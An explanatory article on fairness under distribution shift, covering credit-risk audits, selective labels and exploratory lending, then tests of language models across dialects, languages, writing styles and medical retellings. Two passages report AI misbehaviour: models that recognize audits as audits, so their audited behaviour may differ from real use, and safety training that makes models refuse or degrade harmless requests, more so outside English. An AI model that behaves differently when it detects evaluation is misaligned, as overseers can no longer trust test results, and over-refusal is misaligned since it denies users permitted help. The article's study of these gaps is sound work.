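*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) presents a method that covers a range of group mixes without predicting the future mix. If a model approves 80% of one group and 40% of another, its overall approval rate falls in a straight line from 80% to 40% as the second group's share grows from 0% to 100%. The slope of that line is the demographic-parity gap. The method combines models trained on different mixes to keep the line nearly flat and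 close to a chosen approval rate.

They trained models on income data from California and tested them in 11 other states. Their method stayed closest to the chosen rate in every state, though its results still varied somewhat between states. The guarantee for demographic parity assumes that the data within each group stay the same, but people in the same group differ between states. The guarantee therefore would not cover the rise in the default rate from 10% to 20% in the example. On an older census dataset, the method also lost more accuracy than its competitors when it enforced demographic parity strictly.

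### An audit of Lending Club loans

Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, designed an audit to run after outcomes arrive. They fixed the checks, limits and decision rules before interpreting any results, so they could not pick a favourable reading afterwards. They then trained three types of model on 134,804 Lending Club loans from 2013 and tested them on 293,057 loans from 2016.

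| Check | Result on the 2016 loans |
|---|---|
| Do the models still rank borrowers equally well? | Yes: AUC was 0.62 to 0.66, slightly higher than for 2013 loans |
| Would models trained on 2016 loans do better? | Slightly: AUC rose by 0.008 to 0.016 |
| Do scores match default rates? | No: the average error was 7 to 8 points, but one common correction cut it to 0.5 to 3 points |
| Has each input's relation to default changed? | Moderately for numerical inputs, little for others |
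| Can the audit detect changes that the researchers add to the data? | Clearly only for the largest change, and only with one type of model |

The default rate had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%. A lender that checked only AUC would have missed this increase. The audit results support recalibrating the scores before considering retraining, which might be unnecessary. However, the last check shows that the audit could have missed a moderate change.

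The cause of the rise is unknown. The dataset contains only finished loans, so the 2016 figure may be too high, as explained above. The correction also used the 2016 outcomes, which a lender would not have had when it made those loans.

A lender could repeat the calibration check for each group of borrowers, though Shoeibi and colleagues did not compare groups. Suppose default rates rise by 20 points for a group that makes up 5% of borrowers and by 8 points for everyone else. Adding 8.6 points to every borrower's predicted risk makes the predictions right on average but leaves the small group's risk about 11 points too low.

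### How refusals shape later data

Lenders never learn whether refused applicants would have repaid, however long they wait. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, point out that equal opportunity, a common fairness check, is always met when measured only on approved applicants. It requires that people who would repay are equally likely to get a loan in every group. Among approved applicants, the approval rate is 100% for every group, no matter how many good borrowers the lender refused.

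Predicting the missing outcomes, as in reject inference, can also distort the comparison. For the difference between two groups' repayment rates, they show that

measured difference = true difference + (r₁e₁ − r₀e₀),

where r is the share of a group that the lender refuses and e is the average error in predicted repayment among those people. Take the lender with two risk bands, which refuses 20% of group A and 70% of group B. True repayment rates are 84% and 69%. If predictions for refused applicants are 10 points too optimistic in both groups, the rates appear to be 86% and 76%, and the difference shrinks from 15 points to 10. Equal prediction errors have an unequal effect because the lender refuses more of B.

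The next model then learns from the loans this one approved. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) simulated 500 rounds of lending in which each new model trained on all the loans approved so far. When the model was tested on approved applicants, the default rate among its safest picks appeared to be about 1.4%, but on a representative sample of new applicants it was actually about 21%. If a lender refuses most of a group early on, it will later have few repayment records from that group that could show it was wrong.

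### Approving some applicants in order to learn

A lender can break this cycle by approving some applicants at random. The lender then knows each applicant's chance of approval, and the random choice cannot depend on facts missing from the file. The lender can therefore weight the results without the assumptions that reject inference needs.

Kozodoi and colleagues had data from a company that randomly approved 1,967 applications for very small loans in Spain. In this sample, 66% of borrowers fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of the company's usual borrowers. The researchers used the random loans to check other evaluation methods and found that testing only on approved applicants misjudged AUC by about 0.12.

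To learn this, the company made about 1,300 loans that went bad, roughly 530 more than it would have expected from the same number of usual borrowers. Refusals cannot explain the whole difference. The company had approved 39,579 other applicants and refused 18,047. Even if everyone it refused would have defaulted, the overall default rate would have been 58%, still lower than the random sample's. The sample must therefore have differed in some other way, perhaps in when people applied.

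Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing*, suggest ways to limit the cost of lending to applicants who would usually be rejected. The lender sets a floor below its usual cut-off and approves a few applicants between the two, changing the floor and the number of approvals as it learns. It can also start with small loans. These cost less when borrowers default, but the lender learns more slowly from them because someone who repays a small loan may still default on a large one. The lender still collects no outcomes for people below the floor, so it must infer their risk from assumptions about the overall pattern of scores.

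The trade-off is harder for rare groups. Suppose 500 applicants from a small group fall between the floor and the cut-off, and 30% of them would default. Approving 5% of them at random gives 25 loans and an estimate of the default rate with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Halving that margin takes 100 loans, with about 30 defaults instead of 7 or 8. The group that most needs better data would therefore bear more of the defaults, although about 70 of its members would also receive loans and repay them.

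Random decisions can be objectionable. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) cites the example of deciding bail by a coin flip. Randomly approving a loan seems milder, since the applicant would otherwise be refused, but the loan can still leave the borrower worse off.

The paper's main result concerns how loans affect later applicants. If a repaid loan earns the lender $10 and a default costs it $40, the lender breaks even on people with a 20% risk of default. Suppose repaying lowers a borrower's future risk by 2 percentage points and defaulting raises it by 5. Approving people at the break-even point then lowers their average future risk by 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 5 = 0.6 points. If defaulting instead raises it by 10 points, approval increases their average risk by 0.4 points. Giving enough weight to fairness can reduce the lender's own later losses when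 approval leaves disadvantaged applicants less costly to the lender than refusal would and no group's approval rate falls.

The paper shows that a lender's measured performance can improve because its borrowers have become less creditworthy, which makes some of them easier to classify. A lender that judges itself by accuracy could therefore misread the improvement. If it approves people to learn from the outcomes, it should also track how the loans affect their finances.

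## Testing whether general-purpose models generalize to underrepresented users

A bank or hospital might use a large language model, which is trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, to answer questions, sort complaints or advise patients. It usually can't check directly which users' messages are out of distribution, because developers of language models rarely disclose their training text. By contrast, a lender can search its own training records for people like a new applicant, and some developers of medical image models publish lists of their training images.

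Users can also be underrepresented in more ways. Two people can ask the same question in different languages, dialects or styles, any of which may have been rare in the training text. The tester needs to know whether an ability the model shows with one kind of user carries over to another.

### Estimating what a model saw in training

Testers have three substitutes for the training data: counts from open text collections, the probability the model assigns to a text, and outside knowledge of which languages and dialects have little written text.

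When a model's training text is public, testers can predict its performance well by counting how often facts or terms appear in that text. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the more often a fact appeared in a model's training text, the more likely the model was to recall it, both within individual languages and across all of them. For a closed model, testers have to count in an open collection of text and assume that the training text resembled it. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) partly avoids this assumption by using a model's internal representations to estimate how often a term appeared in its training text. But the method requires access to those representations, which many commercial developers don't give.

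The usual measure based on probability is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p),

where p is the probability that the model gives each token (a word or piece of a word) after reading the ones before it. If each of four words has a probability of 1/2, the perplexity is 2. If one of them is instead a dialect word with a probability of 1/32, it is 4. A high perplexity suggests that the model saw little similar text.

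Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, checked this measure on OLMo, a family of models whose training text is public. OLMo's perplexity for a statement correlated closely with how often the statement's phrases occurred in that text. The researchers then altered the surface form of true and false statements, for example by adding typos or changing the word order. As perplexity rose, the internal representations of several model families separated true from false statements less well.

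Perplexity also predicted which Vietnamese dialects models would handle poorly. *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (Tran, Chau and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on the same 400 tasks in standard Vietnamese and in six regional versions, and measured perplexity with a small separate model.

| Regional version | Perplexity relative to standard | Average drop in score (points) | Drop in reading questions (points) |
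|---|---|---|---|
| Northern | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Southern | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| South-Central | 1.9 | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| North-Central (Thanh Hoa) | 1.9 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| North-Central (Nghe An, Ha Tinh) | 2.7 | 4.7 | 8.3 |
| North-Central (Quang Binh to Hue) | 3.3 | 6.2 | 9.8 |

Relative perplexity and the average drop in scores have a correlation of 0.99 across the six versions, but the relation does not hold across types of task. Rewriting raised perplexity least for multiple-choice questions and much more for judging whether one sentence follows from another, yet scores fell more on the multiple-choice questions.

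Comparisons between languages are even less reliable. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, compared the perplexity of standard English sentences with that of their translations and dialect versions. The ratio to standard English was 3.1 for African American Vernacular English (AAVE), 1.4 for Yoruba and 0.24 for Khmer. Taken literally, the last figure would mean that Khmer is about four times as predictable as English for the models. The ratio is probably this low because the models split Khmer into many small tokens, most of which are easy to predict from the ones before. Perplexity was similarly misleading when Haller and colleagues translated statements into French and Spanish. It hardly changed, but the models' representations became much worse at separating true statements from false ones.

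A model can also become more accurate while its perplexity gets worse. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) followed a model through training and tested it on unfamiliar inputs. The version with the best accuracy had one of the worst perplexities, which the paper links to the model's growing confidence.

Known scarcity is a cruder guide, but it doesn't require access to the model. *Nsanku* (2026) tests translation for 43 Ghanaian languages, 42 of which had never appeared in a major multilingual translation benchmark. Their absence from these benchmarks doesn't prove that they were missing from training. All three substitutes are better for choosing which groups to test than for predicting how badly a model will serve them.

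### Rewriting the same tasks for different users

The most direct test gives a model the same tasks in versions written for different users:

1. The tester chooses tasks that have known answers and resemble the intended use.
2. Speakers of the dialect rewrite each task in their own words, keeping every fact, number and condition.
3. Other speakers check that the new version sounds natural, has the same answer and is no harder for them than the original.
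4. The tester runs the model on both versions with the same settings, and repeats some runs to measure random variation.
5. The report gives results for each type of task and each population, not just an overall average.

Pairing compares two versions of the same task, so a difference in the mix of easy and hard tasks can't cause a gap. A weighted evaluation of a credit model does this by reweighting. But pairing also removes differences that may matter in use. If dialect speakers ask about welfare benefits more often and the model answers questions about benefits poorly, they will get worse answers overall even if the paired test shows no gap.

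*Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2024) is a good model for designing such tests. The researchers hired 13 AAVE speakers to rewrite 1,216 tasks in programming, mathematics, logic and planning. The writers checked one another's work for naturalness, and people who did not speak AAVE checked that the rewrites kept the essential information. Automatic rewriting is cheaper, but performance fell less when the researchers used a program to add typical AAVE features or random changes than it did with the human versions.

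Even careful rewriting introduces errors. Tran and colleagues had two reviewers rate each of their 2,400 Vietnamese rewrites. The ratings for whether a rewrite preserved the meaning were 72.1% "yes", 21.4% "partial" and 6.5% "no". Only 58.4% of the ratings for whether it sounded like the dialect were "yes".

### An example with 400 paired tasks

Suppose a tester has 400 tasks in standard English and in a dialect, with these results:

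| | Solved in the dialect | Not solved in the dialect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved in standard English | 320 | 48 | 368 |
| Not solved in standard English | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| Total | 332 | 68 | 400 |

Accuracy is 92% (368/400) in standard English and 83% (332/400) in the dialect. This 9-percentage-point gap means the error rate more than doubles, from 8% to 17%.

To check whether the gap could be chance, the tester needs only the 60 tasks with different results in the two versions. If the dialect made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to favour either version, and the split would be close to 30 and 30. A split at least as uneven as 48 to 12 would occur about three times in a million. This is the exact form of McNemar's test, which Lin and colleagues also used. The 95% interval for the gap is

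9 ± 1.96 × √(60 − 36² / 400) / 4 = 9 ± 3.7 points,

where 36 is the difference between 48 and 12.

The test rules out chance but not bad rewriting. If 6.5% of the 400 rewrites had lost their meaning, as in the Vietnamese ratings, that would be 26 tasks. In the worst case, all 26 would be among the 48 tasks that the model solved only in standard English. Without them the split would be 22 to 12, which could easily be chance. The tester should therefore ask speakers to recheck those 48 tasks and the 12 it solved only when rewritten, so that the corrections don't all push the result in one direction.

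The average can also hide where the failures are. If 100 of the 400 tasks are questions about medicines, and they account for 24 of the net loss of 36, the gap is 24 points for medicines and 4 points for everything else. But smaller sets give weaker evidence. With 100 tasks and the same proportions as the full set, the split would be 12 to 3, with a p-value of 0.035, which would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for four types of task.

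### Dialects and less common languages

The gap for AAVE has persisted in newer models. In 2026, Yang reran Lin and colleagues' tasks after correcting some of them and making the planning tasks stricter. All eight models did worse overall on the AAVE versions, both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The table shows the results with step-by-step reasoning. The GPT-4o and o1 rows are from the 2024 study and are included for historical comparison.

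| Model | Year of study | Standard English | AAVE | Gap (points) | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 82.6% | 78.4% | 4.3 | 24% |
| o1 | 2024 | 89.2% | 86.6% | 2.6 | 24% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 91.1% | 88.0% | 3.1 | 35% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2026 | 73.7% | 69.3% | 4.4 | 17% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2026 | 66.7% | 65.1% | 1.6 | 5% |

GPT-5.5 had a gap of between 2 and 4 points on all four types of task. GPT-4o had a gap of 11.6 points without step-by-step reasoning, so how a tester prompts a model can matter more than which model they choose.

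Yang also looked for the cause of the accuracy gap. Models often split dialect spellings into more tokens than standard ones, which might make the text harder to process. But when Yang made nine models read the text one character at a time, the gap widened in five and narrowed in four. Yang also measured how each document would change a model's parameters during training. The changes from the same task written in standard English and in AAVE were less similar than the changes from two unrelated documents in standard English. This suggests that what a model learns from standard English carries over only partly to AAVE, as we would expect if AAVE is out of distribution.

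Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, found that language models gave less accurate answers and simpler explanations to prompts in African American English, especially in the social sciences and humanities. However, they used a language model to convert the prompts, so some of the difference could come from the conversion.

In the Vietnamese study, no model was fully stable across dialects. Scores dropped by 2.8 points on average, and they dropped most on reading questions. The researchers had rewritten these questions in dialect but left the passages in standard Vietnamese, so a model had to connect the two. GPT-4o had both the highest score in standard Vietnamese (77.8%) and one of the smallest average drops, about 1 point. The other nine models had at most 9 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about the strongest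 current systems.

For whole languages, the best current scores are much closer together. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives each model's scores on a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects as a percentage of that model's English score.

| Model | Spanish | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
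| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0% | 97.2% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

Scores drop slightly in Yoruba with Fable 5.2 and considerably more with Haiku 5.5. A company that tests the strongest model but deploys a cheaper one could therefore miss most of the drop its Yoruba-speaking users experience. The scores exclude up to 1.7% of questions, which a safety filter blocked or the model didn't answer, and that share is about as large as Fable's entire drop in Yoruba.

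Choosing the right answer from a list is also easier than writing well in a language. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) argues that most multilingual benchmarks mainly measure reasoning and factual recall. Its test has models translate a text through a series of languages and back, then compares the result with the original. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 93.0 out of 100 for languages with plentiful text and 79.4 for languages with little text, where the next-best model scored 64.4.

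### Loans, jobs and complaints

Most tests of decisions about people change only the applicant's name, and recent ones have found little difference between groups. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. They also planted artificial disparities of known size, and their measurements tracked the planted disparities, so the test could detect a gap.

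When the models compared candidates side by side, they favoured whoever came first, and this effect was as large as any demographic difference in the study. Testers should therefore show every pair in both orders. The models also recognized openly designed audits as audits nearly every time, so it is unclear whether they would treat real applications the same way.

Sample size determines how small a gap such a test can rule out. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) gave a version of Google's Gemma 3 model 1,500 mortgage applications, once with a typically White name and once with a typically Black name. The model approved 27.27% of the first set and 27.13% of the second. Only 22 decisions differed, 12 in favour of the White name and 10 in favour of the Black name. The 95% interval for the gap extends about 0.6 percentage points on either side, so the result excludes a gap of 2 points but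 not one of half a point. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used 24,024 pairs of résumés for each model in its test of race. If the same share of decisions differed, that many pairs would narrow the interval to about 0.15 points on either side.

An equal approval rate doesn't mean that a model makes good decisions. An earlier version of the same Gemma model, not yet trained to follow instructions, approved every mortgage application regardless of credit risk, so it would pass any test of whether a model treats applicants the same whatever their names.

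Changing the whole writing style is a harder test of generalization than changing a name or pronoun, which leaves nearly all of the text the same. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, took real complaints from American consumers about financial companies. Two language models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles meant to suggest writers of different ages, regions, education levels and social classes. Three AI systems then decided whether the customer should get money, some other remedy or nothing.

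Older, college-educated and higher-status styles received slightly more generous decisions. In the final test on 1,000 new complaints, every gap in the rate of monetary awards was within 0.5 percentage points. But two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time. Most of these differences had no consistent link to the style's group and came from the exact wording, which model had done the rewriting, the order of the answer options and random variation.

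A comparison of group averages would miss this problem. Suppose rewording complaints causes 30 of 1,000 customers to lose their refund and 30 others to gain one. The refund rate stays the same, but 60 people's decisions depended on phrasing. A bank should therefore report both the gap between groups and the share of decisions that change when only the wording changes.

Priest also tried rewriting every complaint into one plain style before the decision. This cut the education gap by 94% and the social-class gap by 87% for GPT-4o-mini, one of the three systems. For another system it reversed two of the gaps, and it did not make individual decisions more stable. A bank would therefore need to test a remedy that works for one model again before applying it to another.

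### Medical questions in patients' own words

Style made a much larger difference in a test of medical knowledge. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a language model retell 1,000 cases from American medical exam questions in three ways. One version sounded like a doctor's notes, one like a patient under financial strain, and one like a patient who describes illness through family, tradition and metaphor. A separate check confirmed that every original fact was present.

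Twelve open models answered 63.5% of the questions correctly in the clinical version, 54.6% in the financial version and 53.1% in the cultural version. In the financial and cultural versions, where patients did not sound like doctors, the models therefore gave about 26% more wrong answers on average. In one case of dementia, the clinical version stated that the patient had no hallucinations, while in the cultural version the patient denied seeing phantoms or spirits. Eight of 11 models correctly diagnosed Pick's disease from the clinical version, but eight of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which typically involves hallucinations, from the cultural version.

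The retellings differed in more than voice. The two patient versions were more than twice as long as the clinical one, often left out the exact age, and usually added details such as a home remedy. The language model that wrote them was also set to produce more random output. Singh and colleagues checked several of these differences and found that length and added details did not explain the gap, and that missing ages explained only a small part. In 84 of the financial versions, the original text appeared in full after the patient's story, yet accuracy was still 6.8 points lower than for the clinical version. Missing facts alone therefore don't explain the gap, but the study cannot separate the effect of the patient's voice from the effects of the other differences.

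Telling the models to ignore how the patient spoke narrowed the gap by 14%, but only because accuracy fell for the clinical version. Having each model first rewrite the patient's account as a clinical summary worked better. Among the 11 models that could do this, the gap fell from 9.8 to 4.7 points, and accuracy on the patient versions rose by 3.9 points. These models evidently had much of the medical knowledge they needed but could not always apply it to an unfamiliar kind of text. However, the models sometimes invented plausible details when rewriting. All 12 models tested were fairly small, with 3 to 24 billion parameters, so a hospital should repeat the test on whatever model it plans to use.

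Some sensitivity to wording is reasonable, since a doctor may also learn something from how a patient speaks. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) therefore compared models with clinicians and found that models changed their treatment advice more than clinicians did when the patient's gender or the language style of a case changed but the clinical content did not.

Tests that state a patient's race or sex, or imply it with a name, can miss bias because they are small. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) detected no racial or sex gap in the models it tested. However, one part of the study had only six cases for opioid decisions, and its intervals could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. One apparent pattern came from a single name. The study recommends using several names per group and treating the case, not each answer, as the unit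 of analysis, because 100 answers about each of six patients are still evidence about only six cases.

### Safety training in different languages

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found that this training in English alone did not ensure the same behaviour in other languages, even for the same kinds of harm. The training carried over better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech.

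Safety training can also reduce a model's usefulness more for users of languages other than English. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared models with and without safety training in English and five other languages. One measure was how often a judge preferred the answer from the model without safety training when a harmless request superficially resembled a harmful one. In most of the other languages, safety training reduced usefulness more than it did in English, and in many cases it also gave less protection.

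A model's refusal rate on harmful requests is not enough to measure its safety in each language. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) tested models in Hausa, and even a model without safety training got a high refusal score because it couldn't write fluent Hausa. A better test uses matched harmful and harmless requests in each language, and speakers of that language check whether the answers make sense. A model that gives no usable answer to either kind of request should not count as safe.

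### Other causes of a gap

Differences in how groups of users write are natural tests of generalization. They are more realistic than random typos or scrambled sentences, the correct answers are known, and mistakes can leave someone without a refund or a correct diagnosis. A model that can solve a problem in standard English can do the necessary reasoning, so if it fails on the same problem in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), something other than reasoning has gone wrong.

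Faults in a test can make a model seem to generalize poorly across languages. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) examined a popular set of 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, on which GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. Some translations had changed the problem, such as a German version in which "5 less" had become "5 times less". The marking program also misread numbers. French can use a dot to separate thousands, but the program read 2.000 as 2. After the researchers fixed both faults, GPT-5 scored 99.6% in English and 98.4% in French, reducing the gap from 17.6 points to 1.2.

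This correction may have gone slightly too far. The researchers looked for faults in questions that most strong models had failed, and revised them until models could solve them, which could also have removed questions that were hard without being faulty. A gap remained for GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller open model, which scored 81.2% in Swahili and 99.6% in English. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) also found that translation errors measurably lowered accuracy, even after accounting for whether a model could answer the English question.

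Another possible cause is that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect* (2026) asked models to define words from the dialect of Mainz, a German city. GPT-OSS 120B defined 4.9% of them correctly, compared with 91.2% of English words. Reasoning can't supply the meaning of a word the model has never learned, so this failure is more like a thin credit file than a badly fitted model.

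Prejudice is a different problem, because a model can learn it from plentiful data. Priest cites earlier research in which language models judged speakers of African American English more harshly, although the same prejudice did not appear when the text mentioned race explicitly. If the training text often links a dialect with low-status jobs, a model that repeats the link is reproducing its data accurately, and training it on more text of the same kind would make the problem worse.

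A tester can partly separate these causes with follow-up checks on the tasks that a model solves in only one version.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty rewriting | Ask speakers to solve both versions | They reach different answers too |
| Random variation | Run the same version several times | The answer changes without any change in wording |
| Missing knowledge | Give the model a glossary of the dialect | It now solves the task |
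| Prejudice | Ask the model to summarize the facts, then to decide | The summary is right but the decision is less favourable |
| Poor generalization | Ask the model to rewrite the task in standard English, then solve it | The rewriting is right, and it now solves the task |

The last check works best for questions with factual answers. When a model makes a decision about a person, rewriting also removes the style that may have triggered a prejudice, so an improvement could reflect either prejudice or poor generalization. The gap in the study by Singh and colleagues fits poor generalization best, because many models could restate the patient's account and then answer correctly. For the Mainz dialect, missing knowledge is the better explanation.

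### What a high average can hide

A high benchmark average shows that a model can do the tested tasks in the tested form, but not that it can do them as well for everyone. As with a lender's error rate, a small group has little effect on the average. In the example with 400 tasks, if 5% of users wrote in the dialect, average accuracy would be 91.6%, compared with 92% for standard English alone.

A small gap can also be misleading. In the Vietnamese study, the model Vistral lost only about 1.5 points on dialects, but it scored just 51.3% in standard Vietnamese. Gaps in percentage points tend to shrink as scores approach 100%. If one group's accuracy rises from 80% to 98% and another's from 70% to 96%, the gap falls from 10 points to 2, but the second group's error rate goes from 1.5 times the first group's to double.

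### Have newer and larger models closed the gaps?

Newer models have narrowed the gaps between whole languages. An October 2025 version of Anthropic's *multilingual support* listed Claude Opus 4's Yoruba score as 78.9% of its English score, and that of the cheaper Claude Haiku 3.5 as 46.1%. The current figures are 98.5% for Fable 5.2 and 87.0% for Haiku 5.5. The two versions used different translations of the test and different settings, so the exact improvement is uncertain, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain a change this large.

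*M-GATE* (2026) found a similar trend in translation, which it scored from 0 to 1. Between the earliest and latest models it tested, the average score for languages with little text rose from 0.33 to 0.51, and the best recent models reached about 0.74. The average for languages with plentiful text rose only from 0.82 to 0.85, partly because it had less room to improve.

Progress on dialects is harder to see. On the AAVE tasks, the gap was 2.6 points for o1 in 2024 and 3.1 points for GPT-5.5 in 2026. The tasks changed slightly in between, so these results do not prove that the gap has grown, but there is no sign that it has closed.

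Size alone doesn't explain the improvement either. In Yang's tests, the AAVE gap was smaller for the larger Gemma model than for the smaller one (1.6 against 4.2 points), but larger for the larger Qwen model (4.4 against 1.5). Singh and colleagues found that larger models answered more medical questions correctly but lost just as much accuracy as smaller ones when patients spoke for themselves. Newer models differ from older ones in size, training text and methods, and outsiders can't tell which of these helped.

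If a developer closed the Yoruba gap by adding Yoruba text, Yoruba speakers are better served, which is enough for fairness. But Yoruba would then no longer be out of distribution, so the higher score would not show that the model generalizes better to unfamiliar users. To test that, testers need new tasks in languages and dialects where developers have not yet worked to improve the model's performance.
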